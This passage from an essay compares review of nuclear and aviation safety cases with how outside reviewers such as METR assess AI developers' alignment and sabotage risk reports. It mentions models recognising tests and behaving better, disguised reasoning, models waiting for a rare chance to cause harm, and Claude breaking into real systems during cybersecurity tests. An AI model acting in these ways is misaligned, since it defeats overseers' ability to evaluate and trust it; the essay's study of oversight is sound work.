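Reviewing the application by chapter made the danger harder to see. The staff left operators' mistakes during recovery out of chapter 15, on accidents. They also left harmful operator actions out of chapter 18, on human factors, partly because NuScale expected procedures and supervision to prevent them. The company that eventually ran the plant would write those procedures. The risk assessment in chapter 19 could have included such mistakes, but NuScale had not originally considered boron dilution in it. Each omission had an explanation, but together they meant nobody had to show early on that operators could safely refill the reactor.

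The committee had missed the problem too when it reviewed the draft chapters in 2019. It found the problem after it began following boron through the whole plant, although by then it also had NuScale's fuller answers to the staff.

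## Cases in which several reviewers missed the same danger

The ACRS noticed NuScale's boron problem while the reactor was still a design. The three cases below are a corroded reactor in Ohio, the Fukushima accident in Japan, and a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan. In each case, no reviewer stopped the danger in time, and official inquiries later found that somebody at the time had most of the information needed to see it.

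### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of 69 metal tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew the cutting machine, the nozzle tipped over. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and corroded a hole in the vessel's lid, down to a thin stainless steel lining.

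*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the lining as less than a third of an inch thick, slightly bulging and showing signs of cracks. Its designers never meant it to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that workers found the hole only "by chance".

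FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, had years of evidence of a leak. Boric acid clogged the air coolers in the containment building, and staff had to clean them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. Staff normally replaced the radiation monitors' filters monthly, but at times had to replace them daily. From May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory found to contain iron oxide (rust). In April 2000 the company videotaped heavy deposits on the lid, and an engineer's report described red, lava-like boric acid coming out of the openings around it.

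The plant's engineers had also seen boric acid corrode a valve in 1998, when it dissolved one nut completely and 93% of another. In May 2001, one of them presented the lessons at an industry workshop, including the failure to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion.

NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from September 2002, describes what the reviewers did with this evidence:

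- FirstEnergy's independent safety engineering group examined the leak in 1999. It found weaknesses in how staff followed the leakage procedure, but judged the overall response appropriate. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality assurance department.
- Quality assurance auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in getting the lid thoroughly clean during the 2000 shutdown. In fact, the engineers had run out of time and left some of the deposits. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid, the cleaning or the videotapes.
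- FirstEnergy's Nuclear Review Board concluded in 2001 that an active leak was clogging the coolers, which the plant's staff already knew.
- The NRC's senior resident inspector learned of the deposits in 2000, but did not investigate or tell a supervisor. Another NRC inspector, who was at the plant the week the company made the video, checked its response to a report about boric acid on the lid and found it appropriate.

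Most of these people believed the deposits were harmless. The lid was at about 600°F (316°C), so they expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry boric acid crystals, which hardly corrode steel. But tests had shown that boric acid solution could corrode up to four inches of steel a year, and GAO's consultants thought moist acid could persist under a dry crust. Some NRC staff knew of the tests, but most did not appreciate their significance.

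The reviewers also relied on inspections that worked poorly. In 1993 the industry considered this danger and argued that routine inspections would reveal a leak long before the lid became unsafe. The NRC agreed without checking how well companies carried out the inspections. At Davis-Besse, engineers had to look at the lid through small holes, and FirstEnergy had put off cutting larger ones for more than a decade.

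GAO found that the NRC had inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The NRC based that opinion partly on earlier inspections, which had missed the problem. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that a senior NRC official later acknowledged "an institutional failure" in the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown.

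It is less certain how much of the hole existed in 2000. FirstEnergy first concluded that it had developed over years. According to the NRC, a later analysis suggested that it could have formed in a few weeks, but the company commissioned that analysis for a dispute with its insurer, in which it had a financial interest. Even if the later analysis is right, reviewers in 2000 could have found the deposits and looked for their source.

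### Permission to keep running

In 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles in the reactor lids. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, and the pressure inside the reactor would then eject it. The NRC asked operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled its Davis-Besse reactor the following spring, although all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks.

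In September, NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse did not meet four of the five safety principles they were using to judge the request. They later drafted an order to shut the plant. They also put the chance of a nozzle breaking off at about 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that this would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the increase NRC guidance would normally allow from a change to a plant. The estimate did not include corrosion, so the true risk was higher.

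The ACRS discussed the cracks on 9 November, and managers from Davis-Besse presented their case. The transcript in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 487th Meeting* (2001) records that the committee did not plan to write a letter. Committee member Dana Powers was sceptical of the industry's risk estimates, which he said usually came out at "three times the life of the universe" whatever number went in. At the end of November, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and take some precautions until then, and the NRC dropped the order.

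The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. GAO pointed out that nobody could get such proof without shutting the reactor down to inspect it. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the staff experts had unanimously seen no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they did not know about.

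Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff had answered a narrow question about nozzles breaking off, and the reactor ran for those seven weeks with its lid in a far worse state than anyone had considered. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because records were missing.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that the company admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations about the plant's safety. Prosecutors alleged that staff had claimed to inspect parts of the lid they could not see. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. Although the NRC did not depend on FirstEnergy for its budget or jobs, it relied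 on the company for information about the plant. Watching the company's own videotapes would probably have helped the NRC more than another round of letters.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out most of its backup power. Three reactor cores melted. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The water reached roughly 15 metres above sea level, and the reactor buildings stood on ground at 10 metres.

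TEPCO had calculated a much higher figure three years earlier. In 2002 a government earthquake research body had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to Fukushima in 2008 and got a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption and asked a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it, and did not build defences in the meantime. The company gave the figure to its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

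NISA knew of the danger even without that figure. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former science adviser to the government. Its *Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but did not order the company to act.

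An outside expert, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura, also raised the subject in June 2009, when he told a NISA review panel that TEPCO's earthquake assessment had neglected an enormous tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim report the next month and postponed the review of tsunamis.

The commission blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator served the industry it was supposed to control. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the companies for expertise. In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked power companies to help write the explanation of why they did not need to prepare for a long loss of electricity. A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the Japanese system in 2007 and found NISA effectively independent, though it suggested making this clearer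 in law.

TEPCO's managers argued that the 15.7-metre figure was hypothetical. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, finding that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a tsunami, and higher courts upheld the verdict. But a reviewer can ask for a watertight door or a generator on higher ground with less evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

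### The Nimrod's independent adviser

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had written for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The ministry had also hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

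*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE had wrongly assessed the fire hazard in the compartment where the fire probably started. BAE had also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ's representative attended the crucial meeting without having read BAE's reports and raised no objection. The ministry's team took QinetiQ's support as reassurance and did too little checking of its own.

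BAE knew how much work was unfinished, and ground crews knew that Nimrods often leaked fuel. But nearly everyone working on the safety case assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork.

ONR reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common safety case faults in its guidance to inspectors. Several of them concern review:

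- Auditors look at the process of producing a safety case instead of its substance.
- Authors argue that the aircraft is safe instead of asking how a hazard could make it unsafe, so the case becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.
- Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write the case, in enough volume to justify their fees.
- Operators and maintainers contribute little. Those at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed.
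- Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader cannot tell which matter.

ONR adds seven "traps" that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described before the inquiry. One is an imbalance of skills, in which an organisation has people who can write a safety case but nobody who can challenge its assumptions. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, which argues that each awkward fact is acceptable in order to avoid an expensive redesign. Kelly also warned that elaborate diagrams of an argument can make authors and reviewers overconfident.

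The Davis-Besse auditors made the first mistake on Haddon-Cave's list. They confirmed that the paperwork described a thorough cleaning but did not confirm that the lid was clean.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of the serious flaws in safety cases. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they tend to miss the same flaws, the share that gets past both is

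m² + ρm(1 − m)

where *m* is the share each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, which is 12%.

Out of 100 serious flaws, the first reviewer misses 20. This is how much the second one helps:

| Correlation | Flaws the second reviewer catches out of those 20 | Flaws that both miss |
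|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

A company may do better to hire a less skilled second reviewer who thinks differently from the first. In this illustrative example, if the second reviewer misses 40% of flaws but those misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, only 8% of flaws would get past both. Two stronger reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would let 12% through.

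Nuclear risk analysts already make a similar adjustment for mistakes in the control room. In the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the NRC, Swain and Guttmann (1983) give formulas for how much one mistake raises the chance of the next. Under what they call high dependence, the second person's chance of error rises from 20% to 60% if the first person errs, which gives the same 12% chance that both err. They chose the levels of dependence mainly by judgement.

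Several things can make reviewers' errors more correlated. Reviewers may share data, as when the Davis-Besse auditors relied on the engineers' report and the NRC relied on FirstEnergy's letters. Shared training or an industry-wide belief, such as the one about dry boric acid, can have the same effect. People with the same employer may be reluctant to see the same unwelcome facts, and a common deadline can leave all of them too little time for the hardest questions. The usual tests of independence deal mainly with employers and personal interests, so an assessor could pass them all and still rely on the same misleading report as the other reviewers.

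Even reviewers with nothing in common will miss some of the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If half of all flaws are obvious to every reviewer and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest, each misses 20% overall. Two such reviewers would both miss 8% of all flaws, twice the 4% you would get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

Knight and Leveson (1986) found this kind of overlap in a software experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of these tests, far more often than independent mistakes would explain, and eight versions failed together on two of the tests. Writing a program is different from reviewing a safety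 case, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

### Does a safety case invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, who ran that experiment with John Knight, is also a leading critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect evidence of safety. A reviewer who starts from the finished argument will probably check the evidence it contains and overlook what is missing. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design.

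Leveson cites the Nimrod as an example, and Haddon-Cave's comment about self-fulfilling prophecies supports her. But he did not recommend abandoning safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who use the equipment help write them.

Other researchers have tried to build the search for flaws into the argument. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) asks safety case writers to list specific reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and then eliminate as many as they can. The doubts that remain show how much confidence the claim deserves. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also makes defeaters central and asks both writers and reviewers to search for them. For the corroded lid, one defeater would have been "some of the boric acid is wet", and eliminating it would have required somebody to clean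 off the acid and inspect the metal underneath.

Defenders also point out that the alternatives depend on arguments too. A company that follows detailed rules relies on the belief that compliance makes its product safe, and the reasons for that belief may not be written down. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, has spent years reconstructing the argument behind the main standard for aircraft software so that people can examine it.

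Two of the three failures weaken the argument against safety cases in particular. Neither Davis-Besse nor Fukushima had a British-style safety case, yet companies and regulators at both still found reasons to believe what they wanted to. FirstEnergy's letters to the NRC were arguments for safety written by people who wanted to keep the reactor running. Leveson's criticism seems to apply to any review that starts from such a document.

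Listing defeaters is only a partial answer. An author can list only the doubts that are easy to dismiss, and a whole industry can fail to think of the important one. The method would probably work better if someone other than the author wrote the first list, much as ONR's inspectors are supposed to decide what a case should cover before they read it.

### Evidence that safety cases work

Leveson also complained that supporters of safety cases had published many opinions and very little evidence. The evidence has improved only slightly since then. For a NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. ("Assurance case" is the general term for a safety case and similar arguments about other properties, such as security.) They identified seven benefits claimed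 for the method and found some evidence for and against each. Much of the supporting evidence came from the experience of people who use the method, who may be right but are not neutral.

The British government began to require safety cases in the offshore oil industry after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Serious oil and gas leaks later became less common. But companies also replaced equipment and changed their working practices, and the industry got a new regulator, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

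There is better evidence that finished safety arguments contain faults. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety arguments, including one for a proposed radioactive waste store in Switzerland, and found flawed reasoning in all three. Flawed reasoning gives readers less reason to believe an argument's conclusion, though it does not make the system unsafe.

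No large experiment seems to have tested whether reviewing safety cases finds the dangers that matter. A researcher could plant known flaws in several realistic cases and give the cases to reviewers from the same company, from another company and from a regulator. Counting the flaws that both reviewers in each pair missed would allow the researcher to estimate how correlated the reviewers' errors are. To test Leveson's claim about bias as well, the researcher could give some reviewers only the finished argument and ask others to list the ways the system might fail before they read it.

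## How AI developers' alignment claims are reviewed now

The fullest public record of people checking an alignment claim comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since October 2025 it has published reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on dangerous aims of their own. Anthropic employees who did not write the reports have reviewed them, and so has METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR can criticise the argument in public but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

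### The first report and its reviewers

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was a practice run. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic was selling in summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of this kind. Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, had not crossed the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy requires such an argument (Anthropic, 2025), so no decision depended on what the reviewers thought.

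Two Anthropic researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the outside reviewers read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and a draft of the internal review. They also got written answers to questions and interviewed staff. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment. Anthropic published both reviews with the report on 28 October 2025.

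Reading the internal review saved METR from repeating work. It may also have made METR's errors more like Anthropic's, because an outsider who starts from the company's list of doubts is less likely to think of others.

### Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and planned to publish its sabotage report on the model soon after. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report and a revision dated 3 March, and published its findings on 12 March.

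METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic used tests and investigations to look for bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected more. It recommended deeper investigation of both test awareness and disguised reasoning, and judged several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

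METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would not have had that evidence before release. It is also weak evidence about the most worrying kind of model, one that behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to do serious harm.

Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR expected the public version to eventually resemble the March document. METR published its reviews of both versions and explained how they differed, so readers can see what METR thought of the argument before Anthropic improved it. ONR similarly rates a safety case as the licensee first submitted it.

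METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in a wider risk report, dated February 2026, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and saw other unpublished material. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The finding did not oblige Anthropic to restrict or withdraw anything.

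### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, a model that it uses internally and does not plan to release.

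The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a structure that a nuclear inspector would recognise. It makes eight main claims, each with a judgement of likelihood or adequacy. The first is that the models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act covertly. Others are that harm from known misalignment is probably small, and that Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably stop much of what remained.

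The third claim is that severe misalignment which Anthropic doesn't know about, and which affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- So do experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour.
- The processes Anthropic actually used are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
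- The alignment assessment would probably have found it.

Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes. If they do, the fourth argument is weaker, and the first probably is too, because Anthropic presumably learned much of what it knows about earlier models by testing them.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report separately, with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the unpublished version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the misalignment review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic,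 but kept its conclusions.

METR saw the private report and extensive other data for the section on automated research, so that section got a closer review than the one most directly about alignment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

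Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment, and devotes about two pages of the report to the result. Claude might notice a gap in the reasoning, but its review would be least useful if the model did have dangerous aims, which is when a review matters most.

| Anthropic's argument | Review published | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on summer 2025 models | 28 October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, the draft internal review, written answers, interviews | Agreed with the assessment |
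| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Agreed on the overall risk; several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Unpublished materials, answers to more than two dozen questions | Argument did not adequately support the conclusion |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Risk low; methodology questioned |
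| Automated research, August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Risk low; warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Reviews arrive after the model

METR published its two reviews of the August report 97 and 113 days after the date the report applied to. Earlier that year, Anthropic had gone from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about four months. At that pace, the company could easily have replaced a model by the time a careful review of it comes out.

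Outsiders see some models before release, but they have to work quickly. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR (2026) reported that the tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, but still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests did not establish what the model might try to do with its abilities.

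A check before public release can also come too late, because developers use their models internally first. Anthropic may never release Model 2 publicly, but the model could still damage the company's own systems or research. The August report describes a separate review, done before Anthropic uses a model internally.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's and would check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates.

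Gathering evidence for an outside reviewer can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, staff came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as bad.

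That second search was too large for a human team to do by hand. One person reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 250 years to get through all 9.2 million. But a reviewer who relies on Claude's reading will repeat any mistakes in it, including any made by excusing another Claude's behaviour. The reviewer could get some idea of how often that happens by personally reading a random sample.

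METR's first assessment with this wider access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also showed the limits of that access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and describe which conclusions depended on it.

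### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out its rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, and OpenAI promises outside testing in some cases when it is "available and feasible".

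A safety committee of OpenAI's board has more power, because it can require safety measures, up to halting a release. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. The committee's members are company directors, so the public has to trust that they will hear about a problem in time and be willing to act on it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in versions published in 2025, calls for a "safety case" when a model reaches certain levels of capability. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to some large internal deployments and covered misalignment in more detail. The internal governance body can stop a release, but Google does not routinely publish the safety cases or the body's objections.

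Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, criticized the third version of Anthropic's safety policy for dropping the company's unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report.

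Outsiders test models from all three companies. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to its June 2026 progress report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company could leave that exercise without announcing it, so the public might not have known if one had withdrawn after seeing its results. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced some of its judgement calls.

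Governments also test models. The US Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident while testing Mythos 5. These tests can lead a company to delay or change a model, but the company decides whether to do so.

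### What governments require

The main rules in the United States and Europe combine, in different ways, a duty to publish an argument and a duty to let someone audit it. None of them requires a developer to get permission before going ahead.

| Rules | Must developers publish? | Must outsiders check? | Must developers get permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A plan for technical safety controls | Yes, by an auditor the company hires | No |
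| EU AI Act and code of practice | A report to the regulator; a public summary where necessary | Usually, for the riskiest models | No, but the regulator can restrict a model later |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework | No | No |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the dates with the administration's AI task force in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards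 for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The accord sets no date for completing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then release several models before any audit is finished. Depending on what the contract covers, the auditor might check only whether the company follows its own procedures, not whether its alignment argument is sound.

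The government may ask for more later. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had 120 days from mid-October to answer questions about how to handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials frustrated smaller developers by keeping their rules for advanced models private after meeting with the leading companies at the White House in August.

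The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but companies that do not sign must comply in some other way.

A developer that follows the code assesses four kinds of risk, including losing control of the model. It sends the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, normally by the time it puts the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for the office to agree. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. From August 2026 the Act lets the Commission demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict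 a model or have it withdrawn.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. They must also give the state, but not the public, regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act is similar and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

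Congress could override these state laws. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have replaced significant parts of them with federal rules.

### Proposals for auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is the most detailed plan for a better system. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how sure outsiders can be after an audit. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the fourth, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Each higher level requires more access to people, records and models. The paper proposes the first level as a starting point for advanced developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

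The levels are useful because "audit" can describe very different things. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the fourth level, and METR's review of the August misalignment section, which was based on one document, would be near the bottom of any such scale.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that companies also employ auditors of their own. It sorts what an auditor might need into four kinds of information, using categories from earlier work by Aidan Homewood and colleagues:

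- structural, such as who in the company decides what
- procedural, such as the policies that staff should follow
- operational, such as records of what staff did
- technical, such as the models themselves and the systems that train them.

The first kind carries little security risk, and much of it is nearly public. Without operational records, auditors can confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. Technical access carries the greatest security risk, because a stolen model could be misused, but without it auditors can give no assurance about the model itself, including whether an alignment claim about it is true.

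### Secrecy, cost and capture

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who researches risks from AI, doubts that auditors have firm standards to apply, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra thinks companies should publish their evidence so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

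Anthropic argues that some evidence would help criminals or competitors, so trusted evaluators should see it and publish their conclusions. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it has asked the reviewers of some reports to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a partial safeguard, but information that would speed up other developers is also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company removed a passage to avoid speeding them up or to protect its own business.

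The public version of the August report left out most of Anthropic's doubt about one estimate. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but people outside Anthropic learned what it omitted only because METR had read both versions.

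The cost of these reviews is harder to assess, because the companies and METR have published little about it. A shortage of qualified auditors may be the larger constraint. An auditor needs to understand how advanced models are trained, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies or could earn more there. If six companies hire auditors by the same date, some will probably have to settle for a general consultancy that is good at checking procedures.

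The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside.

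METR has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments and disputed parts of others, which suggests it doesn't simply approve what it is given. But each time it gave a view on the overall level of risk, it agreed with Anthropic, and the public can't tell whether that is because the risk was low or because the reviewers and the company think alike. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason to be careful about how it disagrees.

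How auditors are paid could make this worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* examines the danger of letting the audited company pay, which is the usual practice in financial auditing and seems likely under the White House accord. An auditor that expects to bid for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing each company's auditor, so that an auditor would not lose its next job for writing a critical report.

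## What each nuclear arrangement would require of an alignment claim

In this example, an AI developer wants to use a new model in its own safety research. The model would write code, run experiments and summarise the results, including results on whether the developer's next model is safe. The developer claims that the model will not deliberately undermine this work. The developer, the model and the figures are invented, and applying nuclear procedures to them takes some guesswork.

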